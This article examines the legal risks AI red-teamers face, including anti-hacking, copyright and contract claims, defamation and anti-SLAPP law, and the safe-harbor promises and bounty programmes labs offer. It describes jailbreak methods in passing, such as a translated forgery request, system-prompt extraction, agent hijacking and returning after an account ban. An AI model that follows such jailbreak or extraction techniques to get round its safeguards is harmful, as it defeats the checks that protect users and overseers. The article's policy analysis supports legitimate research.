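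A tester who defeats a lab's hacking claim can still lose the case, because contract claims tend to survive when more serious ones fail. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held that collecting publicly available profiles probably did not break the main US anti-hacking law. LinkedIn then won on its contract claims, and in 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. hiQ was a business that collected data on a large scale, so a student would probably not face a judgment that large.

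### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids people to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. For years some prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms of service lacked authorization. On that reading, the student's breach of contract would also be a federal crime.

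The case closest to hers is *Sandvig v. Barr*. Academics wanted to create fictitious job-seekers to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms banned fake profiles, so the academics sued the government over the threat of prosecution. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a site's terms is not, by itself, a crime under the Act. The academics planned to break the rules to test a system in the public interest, as the student did. But this was one trial judge's ruling, and other courts do not have to follow it.

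The Supreme Court narrowed the Act for everyone the next year. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), *Van Buren v. United States* held that people exceed their access when they obtain information from off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files or databases. They do not exceed it by using permitted access for an improper purpose. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so he did not exceed his access, even though his motive was corrupt.

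The student only sent prompts and read the answers, both of which the lab allowed. Its lawyers could argue that forbidden output is itself an off-limits area, but the analogy is poor because the model composed the forgery instructions when she asked, rather than retrieving them from a restricted file. The argument would be much stronger against someone who got the model to reveal another customer's conversation or open files on the lab's internal network. Her defence is strong but not certain to succeed, partly because the Supreme Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract can make part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

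A tester's defense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is weaker if the lab has told her to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company lacked authorization once it ignored Facebook's written demand to stop. Opening a new account after a ban, as Reid Southen did with Midjourney, may therefore be riskier under the Act than jailbreaking the model.

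A 2026 case about AI agents leaves that risk in place. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser includes an assistant that shops through customers' Amazon accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the trial judge relied on *Power Ventures* when she ordered Perplexity to stop in March. The Ninth Circuit threw out that order in August because the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The ruling helps companies that build automated testing tools more than the people who use them, since the person directing the tool remains responsible, as the security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) observes. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) points to a footnote in which the court preserved Amazon's power to regulate its users through private terms of service.

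A lab can accuse a tester of hacking without bringing a hacking claim. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, using examples in which ChatGPT reproduced its articles almost word for word. Two months later, OpenAI alleged in a court filing that the Times had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products, and that the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that broke its terms of use. The newspaper's lawyer replied that the Times was simply using the product to look for evidence of copying.

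OpenAI mostly described persistent prompting, which does not amount to breaking into a computer as *Van Buren* defines it. The persistence may bear on how often ordinary users would see such output, and that was a fair point for OpenAI to make in its defence. OpenAI made the allegation while asking the court to dismiss parts of the Times's case, and did not sue over it. A student applying for jobs might find such an allegation harder to ignore than a newspaper with a large legal budget would.

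### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Leonard Bailey, a department official who helped develop the policy, has since said that the department never wanted to prosecute such work. The policy makes that attitude more dependable, but it does not bind state prosecutors, who have computer crime laws of their own, or stop a lab from suing. A later administration could also withdraw it.

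The policy protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability", but it is unclear how much AI testing that covers. An attack in which planted text takes over another user's AI agent certainly qualifies. The student's jailbreak probably does too, since she defeated a safeguard, though a sceptic could say it made no computer less secure. If she had instead shown that the chatbot marks down job applications from women, she would have found a serious fault, but most people would not call it a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, lists discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic output and synthetic intimate imagery among the uncertain cases.

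The gap has a limited effect because the same policy also rules out charges based only on ordinary breaches of a website's terms. The department's example was fictional accounts on hiring sites. A bias tester who only breaks the usage policy therefore has little to fear from federal prosecutors. The definition of security matters more if she also does something that looks like unauthorised access, such as returning under a new name after a ban. A security researcher who did the same could invoke the policy's promise about good-faith research, but she might not be able to.

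### The Copyright Office's partial win for testers

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it unlawful to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998, largely to stop people from breaking the encryption on films and music. AI software can also be a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that a court might treat a chatbot's safeguards as access controls and find that jailbreaking it violates Section 1201.

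Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers requested one for AI "trustworthiness" research, including tests for bias and harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the idea, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024).

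The Librarian refused the exemption because the Register had concluded that researchers probably did not need it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation* (2024) went through the barriers that researchers said they had to get around:

- **Accounts.** A login system is a real lock, but someone who opens a new account after a ban still enters a valid password. Most trial courts that have considered the point say this isn't circumvention. The Register added that she was not approving of the conduct.
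- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A tester who slows down automatically to stay under the cap is complying with it, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do so.
- **Safeguards against forbidden output.** A lock in the statute's sense requires the user to supply something, such as a key or password, to get in. A chatbot's safeguards require nothing of the kind, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass them. In one experiment before the Register, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though nobody was attacking them.

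The system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt. The Register concluded that any penalty for using one comes from how the company reads its terms of service, not from breaking through an access control. On this view, the student did not violate section 1201 by translating her request.

The Register also doubted that section 1201 was what deterred researchers. The petitioners' own evidence was mainly about losing accounts, which an exemption would not prevent. They cited a paper by Longpre and colleagues on the law's chilling effect, but she noted that it gave no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. She accepted that petitioners don't have to produce an actual threat of litigation, but she still gave real weight to the lack of one. That seems a fair reading of the evidence she had.

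The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law called this both cause for celebration and not-so-great news. A tester who receives a threatening letter about section 1201 can now quote the government's own analysis in reply, but the analysis is not an exemption, and a court could disagree with it. The Center's sister group, the Hacking Policy Council, had asked for the clarification, so it had an interest in presenting the result as a success, but "partial win" is about right. The Register also argued that an exemption might imply that similar research outside its wording was illegal.

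One government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, disagreed with the Register about jailbreaks. It thought that getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it, would be circumvention if the developer had trained the model not to reveal them. Many testers extract system prompts, though the student did not. The agency also asked the Register to read the existing exemption for security research broadly enough to include some tests for biased or infringing output, and she declined.

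According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. Anyone arguing for an exemption for AI research would strengthen their case by naming a project that someone abandoned because of section 1201.

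### Trade secrets and confidentiality

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under US federal law, the lab would have to show that the tester obtained such a secret by improper means, or disclosed one that the tester had a duty to keep. A weakness that any customer could find by typing in another language is unlikely to qualify as a secret. Reverse engineering is also not improper in itself under federal law. A lab might answer that its terms forbid reverse engineering, which makes it less clear whether the tester's methods were proper, but the lab would still have to show that the information was a trade secret.

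A system prompt is a better candidate for trade secret protection. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used manipulative prompts to extract its system prompt. OpenEvidence claimed trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract, computer fraud and circumvention under section 1201. The case is very different from one involving good-faith research, because Pathway was a competitor and OpenEvidence also accused it of using someone else's medical credentials to gain access. But a lab might use the complaint as a template for suing a tester who extracts its system prompt.

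Invited testers and contracted evaluators who sign non-disclosure agreements give up a good deal of legal protection in exchange for access. If the student had tested the same model before release, under an agreement like OpenAI's, the lab could sue her for publishing her transcripts without approval. It would not need to prove that the transcripts were valuable or secret in the statutory sense, and it would have a decent chance of getting an injunction.

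### Defamation

To win a defamation case in the US, a lab would have to prove that the tester published a false statement of fact that damaged the lab's reputation. A well-known lab would usually also have to prove that the tester knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. A lab would therefore find it very hard to win a defamation case over an honest report of what its model wrote.

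The legal risk lies in what a tester writes around her result. Her logs will show whether "The model answered 41 of our 50 requests" is true, but she may have no evidence that "The company knew about this and shipped it anyway." Models also change without notice and can answer the same prompt differently on different days, so the lab may fail to reproduce her result and say so in good faith. She could address most of that problem with dated transcripts and the exact name of the model version.

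English defamation law is less favorable to testers because defendants generally have to prove that what they said was true. However, a company must show serious financial loss, and the law protects statements in peer-reviewed journals unless the author acted with malice. A student who posts her findings on a blog first would not have the journal protection.

### The cost of a weak lawsuit

A lawsuit can hurt a tester even if the lab loses. In the US each side normally pays its own lawyers, and defending against even a weak claim can cost more than a graduate student earns in a year. If the case reaches discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other, the lab could ask for the tester's drafts, her messages and the names of people who helped her. A letter threatening to sue costs the lab almost nothing and may be enough to deter her.

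Lawyers call a lawsuit meant to silence public criticism a SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation. Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws to end these cases early. In California, a tester sued by a lab must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The lab must then show that it has a real prospect of winning. If it can't, the judge strikes the claim and the lab pays the tester's legal fees.

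*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* is probably the best guide to how a lab's lawsuit against an AI tester would work. The Center, a nonprofit, reported that hate speech had increased on X after Elon Musk bought it. X sued in July 2023, alleging that the group had broken the terms of service by collecting posts and had used someone else's login to a data tool. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (The Nightly, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*).

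X tried to recover the cost of bad publicity through contract law rather than by suing for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false. The judge rejected that approach. He also dismissed the computer fraud claim because X had not shown the kind of loss that the Act covers, such as the cost of responding to damage to its systems. A lab suing the student over lost customers would face the same difficulties.

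The Center needed eight months and a prominent law firm to win, and X's appeal to the Ninth Circuit then created more legal work. Few testers could defend such a case without free legal help.

Anti-SLAPP protection has also weakened in the federal courts that matter most to AI labs. Defendants in the Ninth Circuit used to be able to appeal immediately if a judge denied their anti-SLAPP motion to strike a claim, but the court ended that right in October 2025 (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*). A defendant who loses the motion may now have to go through the whole case before a higher court reviews the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* concludes that state courts now offer significantly stronger protection, although the prospect of recovering legal fees still makes the motion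 worthwhile in federal court.

This gives a lab a reason to include a computer fraud claim that it expects to lose. A federal claim allows it to sue in federal court, and California's anti-SLAPP law does not apply to federal claims. The student would have to defeat that claim through ordinary litigation, at her own expense. A promise from the lab not to sue would spare her all of this if it covered her work.

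### European law

European law is more favorable than American law to testers accused of hacking. According to the preamble of the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for a criminal prosecution. American researchers had to go to court for a similar assurance. National laws in Europe still vary, and the directive does not stop a lab from suing for breach of contract.

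Legal protection for researchers who go beyond ordinary use of an account depends on the country they work in. Latvia published a draft law in July 2026 that would let people probe important services and infrastructure for vulnerabilities. *Policy Pulse* points out that the draft judges researchers partly by what happens to the system and not by what they intended. A careful researcher could therefore lose protection because a fragile server crashed. In Britain, according to *Policy Pulse*, a proposed defence to the Computer Misuse Act would cover only about 300 of 69,600 security researchers.

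The EU also has an anti-SLAPP directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2026. It lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early and make the claimant pay the costs. It covers only cross-border civil cases, but a lawsuit by an American lab against a researcher in Europe would normally count as one.

### Output that is illegal to create

The forgery instructions broke the lab's rules, but the student committed no crime merely by receiving them. However, a tester who proves that a model can make child sexual abuse imagery by generating it may commit an offence. No lab can give her permission, since a company cannot waive the criminal law. Reporting her to the authorities isn't retaliation if the lab would report anyone else who produced the same image. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find.

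*United States v. Anderegg*, an October 2026 ruling by a US federal appeals court, gives testers of hosted models very little to rely on. According to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026), the court held that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated child abuse images at home, provided that they show no real person and never leave the house. A hosted model produces its images on a company's computers and sends them over the internet. A tester also can't be sure that a generated face doesn't belong to a real child.

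British law has no such exception. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet confirms that creating, possessing or distributing these images is illegal even when AI made them. The Act adds an offence of possessing or adapting a model optimised to produce them, with a maximum sentence of five years. A researcher who downloaded a model and retrained it at home to test how easily an offender could do the same would therefore risk prosecution for the model itself.

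The same Act lets ministers authorise testers by making regulations that give named people or organisations a defence while they check what a model can produce. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the government had technology firms and child safety charities in mind. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extended the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the regulations might make it a crime to breach the testing conditions. The Act became law in April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions came into force that June.

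The scheme's one clear advantage for independent testing is that a minister decides who may test. A lab that disliked an authorised charity's findings could not make its work illegal again, though it could still refuse to give the charity an account. A short list seems reasonable given the material involved, but it will favour organisations with secure premises and lawyers, and a student working alone is very unlikely to be on it. If she suspects that a model can produce abuse imagery, she should report what made her suspicious and leave the test to someone authorised to run it.

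## Company promises not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers

A lab can't make illegal testing legal, but it can give up its own right to sue. A *legal safe harbor* is a public promise not to bring legal claims against research that follows stated rules. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to suspend or restrict researchers' accounts. Software companies have promised for years not to sue people who report security bugs. Several AI labs have made the same promise, but they have mostly excluded jailbreaks and harmful output, and they have committed to very little on protecting researchers' accounts.

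### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues published model wording for both promises in March 2024. Under their legal safe harbor, a lab agrees not to bring or threaten legal action against good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. Four narrower commitments follow:

- The lab makes no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that the researcher got around a technical lock.
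- It treats the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. The lab's consent should also make a criminal charge harder to bring.
- It waives any terms of service or usage policy that would forbid the research. This helps the student with the forgery jailbreak most, since breach of contract is the one claim that fits her case well.
- If somebody else sues the researcher, the lab takes steps to make known that she acted in good faith.

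A company's promise does not stop others from taking legal action. A film studio could still sue an artist whose prompts made an image generator produce copies of the studio's characters. Longpre and colleagues leave the testing of illegal output to governments.

The technical safe harbor is weaker, because the lab would promise only "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would run an access programme with independent and timely review of proposals, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and reinstate researchers it had penalised for good-faith work. It would also agree not to restrict research because it is against the company's interests. This is the only clause aimed directly at retaliation, and it is probably the hardest to enforce, because the lab holds nearly all the evidence of its own motives.

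Researchers could investigate anything the model does, including output the usage policy forbids. In return, they would have to keep to the systems the lab has opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. The student would lose this protection if she published her jailbreak without telling the lab.

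More than 350 people signed a 2024 open letter asking labs to adopt both promises. The clearest result came in late January 2024, before the letter appeared, when OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper.

### Why a promise not to sue is not enough

Suppose a lab promises only not to sue. The student sends her translated request, and a filter closes her account. The lab has kept its promise, but she can't run the other experiments in her thesis. Although a lawsuit would be worse, it is much less likely. Several companies have suspended researchers, while there are no reports of an AI lab suing a careful academic tester.

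Suspension also deters good-faith researchers more than malicious users. In a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, the paper's lead authors warn that researchers will avoid studying the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. A forger who loses an account can open another under a false name, but a student researcher uses her real name and may lose an account that her supervisor pays for and her group needs.

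A promise not to suspend accounts would also be incomplete by itself, because a lab could leave a critic's account open and still send her a letter accusing her of hacking. But a promise not to sue is far easier for a lab to make, since most of the claims it gives up are weak and bringing them would look terrible. To keep a promise about accounts, a lab needs staff who can tell researchers from impostors quickly and at scale. The need for such staff probably explains why labs have offered researchers legal protection without account protection, though a lab that wanted to keep some power over its critics would make the same choice.

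### What labs have promised so far

When Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in early 2024, none had a legal safe harbor that clearly covered all AI safety research. OpenAI came closest after its January change. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" if testers immediately reported any output that broke its rules, but made no promise not to sue them. Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor. The paper's text lists Google among companies with safe harbors, but its table does not. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

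The next table gives more recent terms where they exist. Meta's are from 2024 and may have changed.

| Lab | Jailbreaks and harmful output | Legal promise |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Outside the public bounties; a private programme pays for biological jailbreaks (2026) | Covered research on model behaviour as well as security (July 2024) |
| **Anthropic** | Outside the public bounty; a private programme pays for biological jailbreaks (2026) | Security research only, with good faith at Anthropic's sole discretion (2026) |
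| **Google** | Outside the AI bounty; users report them within the product (2025) | None in the 2024 comparison table |
| **Meta** | Outside the safe harbor (2024) | Security and privacy flaws, including leaks of training data, at Meta's sole discretion (2024) |
| **xAI** | Outside the bounty; researchers report them by email (2026) | None in its reporting rules (2026) |
| **Microsoft** | The Copilot bounty is for security vulnerabilities (2026) | A legal safe harbor for bounty research (2026) |

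Labs have a decent reason for keeping jailbreaks out of their bug bounties. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". When Google relaunched its AI rewards in October 2025, it said that it cares about jailbreaks but thinks a reward programme is the wrong way to handle content problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports. If Google also paid for every rude or dangerous answer, people could produce thousands of them to claim rewards.

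A lab that has reasons not to pay for jailbreaks can still promise not to sue the people who find them. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI paid nothing for jailbreaks but promised its safe harbor to "model issues research" that followed the rules. Those rules prevailed over any conflicting agreement, such as the terms of service. Other labs could do the same without spending more on rewards. OpenAI did not mention a safe harbor when it announced its safety bounty in March 2026, so a researcher should check the current programme rules before relying on the older promise.

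Anthropic is more restrictive. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the research it covers. Its public bounty rules of May 2026 also put jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope, though Anthropic says it wants to hear about such problems and asks people to email it. If the student did so, she would be admitting to a breach of the usage policy, and Anthropic promises her nothing in return in either document. It might well thank her, but she has to take that on trust. Even security researchers have no assurance that it won't suspend their accounts, because its promise to them covers only legal action.

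xAI offers the least. It asks researchers to email its safety team about jailbreaks and tells bounty participants that they take part at their own risk. It also limits what they can recover from the company to $200, even if xAI breaks its own bounty terms. The bounty rules of X, which handles security reports for xAI, contain no safe harbor. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for security vulnerabilities in its AI assistant and refers researchers to a legal safe harbor.

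Appeals have improved a little since 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Anthropic. Anthropic now has an online form for suspended users, as OpenAI does, but each company's own staff decide the appeals.

### HackerOne's standard wording

A researcher who tests five labs' models has to read five policies, and may need a lawyer to compare them. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, tried to fix this in January 2026 with a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt, called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). An adopter agrees not to sue over good-faith AI research and exempts that research from conflicting terms of service. If a third party sues the researcher, the adopter also confirms on request that she acted in good faith.

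HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* has a much wider scope than most labs' own terms. It covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", including the student's jailbreak and also the tests for bias that the US Justice Department's policy may leave out.

The safe harbor protects only research that people report to the company, so it doesn't cover someone who goes straight to a newspaper. It also contains no promise not to suspend accounts. A researcher might argue that a lab can't suspend her for breaking terms it has waived, but labs often keep the right to close an account for other reasons, or for no reason. HackerOne tells its customers that adopting the safe harbor does not change the scope of their programmes. A lab could therefore display the badge while listing jailbreaks as out of scope, and researchers would have to guess which statement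 applied.

It is hard to find an AI lab that has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's launch announcement named Anthropic as a customer but did not name any adopters. As of May 2026, the programme record for Anthropic's public bounty did not mark the safe harbor as adopted. OpenAI has run its bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform, though it could still copy HackerOne's text. Neither lab responded to CyberScoop's request for comment for *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

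HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programmes, but customers must opt in to the AI version. Even the older one has spread slowly since 2022. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of a security testing tool, found it in 171 of the 590 programmes visible to the auditor's account. Some of the other 419 probably have a safe harbor in their own wording, as Anthropic does, so the figure understates how many companies promise not to sue.

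### Who judges good faith

All of these promises depend on someone deciding whether the researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic's 2026 bounty rules give the company "final and sole discretion" over that question, the same phrase that Longpre and colleagues objected to two years earlier. They consider this discretion the most important thing to change, because a promise offers little protection if the lab can declare any critic malicious.

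The clause is slightly less bad than it sounds. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its listed rules, and it applies policy changes only to flaws that people report after the change. Courts in California and many other states also tend to expect a company to use contractual discretion honestly, so Anthropic would struggle to defend a finding of bad faith based only on an embarrassing result. But a researcher would have to go to court to make that argument, and the clause makes her less likely to dare.

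HackerOne's guidance is fairer. It says a company should not decide alone whether research qualifies for protection, and that if the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted practice in security research. It also says a company should not withdraw protection after the fact because of a later disagreement. Unfortunately, these terms are in HackerOne's advice to customers but not in the statement customers adopt. The guidance also doesn't name anyone to decide if the two sides still disagree.

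If a lab sues despite a promise that leaves nothing to its discretion, the researcher can show the judge the policy and her logs, and the court can decide whether the promise protects her. This is slow and expensive, but the lab's lawyers know that a judge will read the same documents, which should discourage threats to sue over weak claims. Courts are much less useful for suspended accounts, because a $20-a-month subscription isn't worth the legal fees.

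Longpre and colleagues would rather have universities, nonprofits or a government research programme decide which researchers' accounts are protected from suspension. Each institution would receive its own access keys, give them to researchers it trusted, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in social media research, as the intermediary for access to Meta's user data. A university knows its own staff and has little stake in a lab's reputation. However, the lab would still choose its partner institutions, and Longpre and colleagues concede that it might leave out the more critical ones. The scheme would also miss people with no institution to vouch for them, such as Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney banned.

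### Review before testing or appeal after suspension

Longpre and colleagues sketch a process that combines registration before testing with review after an account is flagged. A researcher registers her name, institution, account key, sensitive topics and timetable before she starts. If a filter later flags her account, the lab looks up the registration and checks whether it recognises her institution, whether her prompts match the plan, and whether she has followed the disclosure rules. If the lab still has concerns, it can suspend her and tell her supervisor why. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days. The lab may simply suspend anyone who has not registered.

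Registration spares a careful researcher the interruption, which matters most if she has a deadline. Its main drawback is that the lab learns what she is looking for, and could quietly fix the weakness before she measures it or prepare a rebuttal. An exempt account may also give misleading results. If a lab defends its model partly by banning people who keep trying jailbreaks, a tester it has agreed not to ban can't find out whether that defence works.

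An appeal needs no advance notice, so it suits people who find a flaw by accident. But 30 days is a long time to be without an account, and a researcher who wins her appeal near the end of that period may already have missed the conference where she planned to present.

Keeping the registration sealed would preserve most of both benefits. The student could file a dated plan with her university, which would send it to the lab only if the lab suspended her. The lab would get evidence that she had planned the research before she had any reason to invent an excuse, and she would keep the element of surprise. The university could not prevent the first suspension, so the plan would be of little use unless the lab restored her account within a day or two.

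### Vetted access

Anthropic and OpenAI already protect some people who attack their models, by admitting them to private programmes. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Participants get free access to a version of the model with the same safeguards as Anthropic's latest system, but may use it only for authorised red teaming. In effect, a few people have a technical safe harbor, because the lab has given them accounts to use for breaking its rules.

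In July, OpenAI made a similar programme for biological risks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. OpenAI also has a network of outside red-teamers it commissions for particular jobs. According to CyberScoop, some members may take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

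These programmes are sensible for the dangerous material they cover, but they are a poor substitute for a general safe harbor. The lab chooses the participants and the subject. Anthropic's participants work from a set of biological questions that Anthropic supplies, so a student who wants to study forgery or bias has no programme to apply to. Participants also give up much of their freedom to publish. Anthropic forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. That may not bother a researcher who mainly wants to help Anthropic improve its safeguards, but one who wants to tell the public how well those safeguards work would probably do better with an ordinary account, despite the risk of losing it.

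Security professionals can also use OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026. It lets people who verify their identity use OpenAI's models for defensive work that a filter might otherwise block, such as looking for security holes in their employer's software. Verification doesn't give them permission to attack the models' own safeguards. But the scheme shows that a lab can verify many people's identities and relax its filters for those it trusts, which is most of what a technical safe harbor would need.

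### Attackers who pose as researchers

One objection to these promises is that criminals will claim to be researchers. A lab can't observe a user's intent, and a forger who gets caught has a reason to say he was testing the safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do, and that the lab or a court can judge this afterwards. A forger who sells the instructions, or never reports the flaw, does not meet the conditions for protection, so the lab can still ban or sue him. This answer seems right for lawsuits, because a lab has months to investigate before it files a claim, and by then the difference between a published safety paper and a batch of forged prescriptions is usually clear. Longpre and colleagues say that the trade-offs need more empirical study, and nobody has yet tried a full technical safe harbor at a large lab.

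The answer works less well for automated suspensions. A filter may act within seconds, before the researcher has done anything to distinguish them from a forger who sent identical prompts. A lab can't exempt everyone who claims to be doing research, but it could limit the damage by blocking only the forbidden answers and leaving the rest of the account working while a person checks.

Checking whether suspended users are researchers would not have to cost much. Suppose a lab suspends 100,000 accounts a month and 2,000 of the owners say they are researchers. At half an hour each, reviewing those claims would take 1,000 hours a month, or six or seven full-time staff, which a company that pays $50,000 for a single jailbreak can afford. Reviewers could ask for evidence from before the suspension, such as a registered plan or an earlier report to the lab. People could fake some of this evidence,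 but they have little reason to as long as they can open a new account in five minutes.

Anonymous researchers are harder to protect because nobody can judge what they did next without knowing which accounts were theirs. Yet some have good reasons to hide their names, for example because they hope to work at the lab or their employer is one of its customers. A pseudonym would solve much of this problem, and Anthropic already uses something close to one for security testing. Its bounty rules require testers to open their accounts with a HackerOne email address and include their HackerOne username in the requests they send. This lets Anthropic recognise test traffic as it arrives without asking for a legal name. It could accept the same label from people who test for jailbreaks. A lab could give new usernames less leeway, since an attacker could register one but could not easily fake three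 years of accepted reports.

The case for vetting researchers before they test a model is strongest for biological findings, because once someone has read detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, no later judgement about their intentions can undo that. An attacker could extract the instructions, keep a copy and report the jailbreak the same day, and everything the lab could see would look like good conduct. If the lab checked identities before granting access, he would also have more reason to pose as a researcher, because he could no longer open another account if suspended. People who have not been vetted will still sometimes find these flaws. Anthropic has a public form where anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats, and a lab that wants such reports should tell the people who send them whether they will keep their accounts.

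None of this justifies requiring researchers to apply before they test whether a chatbot is biased, or even whether it will help with forgery. A lab could publish a short list of subjects that researchers need permission to test and extend its safe harbor to everything else.

Cyber findings fall in between. Malware that a tester runs only on an isolated machine hurts nobody, so the lab can still learn a lot from what she does later. The lab can see her prompts but not that machine, and a skilled attacker will disguise what he is doing. Even so, a request to break into a practice server is easier to defend than one that names a working hospital.

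## Rules for reporting and publishing a flaw

Most promises not to sue protect only researchers who report a flaw privately and wait before publishing it. People in software security call this coordinated disclosure. The finder sends the company a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The company acknowledges the report, usually within days, then checks it and works on a fix. The finder publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, or sooner if the fix is ready.

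Waiting to publish protects users, who get a fix before attackers learn about the problem, and a fixed deadline protects the finder. If a company could ask for more time whenever it liked, it could keep her quiet for years without threatening her or closing her account, just by emailing every month to say that engineers were still looking into the flaw. If she gives every company 90 days and says so in her first message, a company will also struggle to portray her as someone with a grudge when she publishes on day 91.

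Disclosure deadlines seem to make companies fix flaws faster. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2010 research that found disclosure greatly accelerated software companies' fixes. But the 90-day deadline is only a custom, and it works because the finder is free to publish. If she has signed a contract that lets the company decide when she may speak, the custom doesn't help her.

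### Why AI flaws fit the process badly

Ordinary software flaws usually behave the same way every time, but an AI model may refuse a request one day and answer it the next. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that some, including Meta, exclude problems that testers cannot reproduce consistently. An attack that hijacks 30% of the agents it targets would fall short of the 50% that OpenAI's safety bounty requires, but someone who used it on 1,000 people's agents could expect to hijack about 300 of them.

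Many AI flaws also have no complete fix. Suppose the student's translated forgery request gets an answer 41 times in 50, and the lab's new filter reduces that to 6 in 50. The flaw is now rarer, but there is no clear date on which the lab fixed it. Piao and colleagues report that Google has told researchers that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". If no fix is coming, waiting 90 days helps users much less, although the lab might use the time to improve its monitoring.

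A tester who reports a flaw to only one company may leave many others exposed. Labs train similar models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one often works on others. Other companies also build products on those models, and a tester who finds a flaw in a shopping assistant may not know whose model it runs on.

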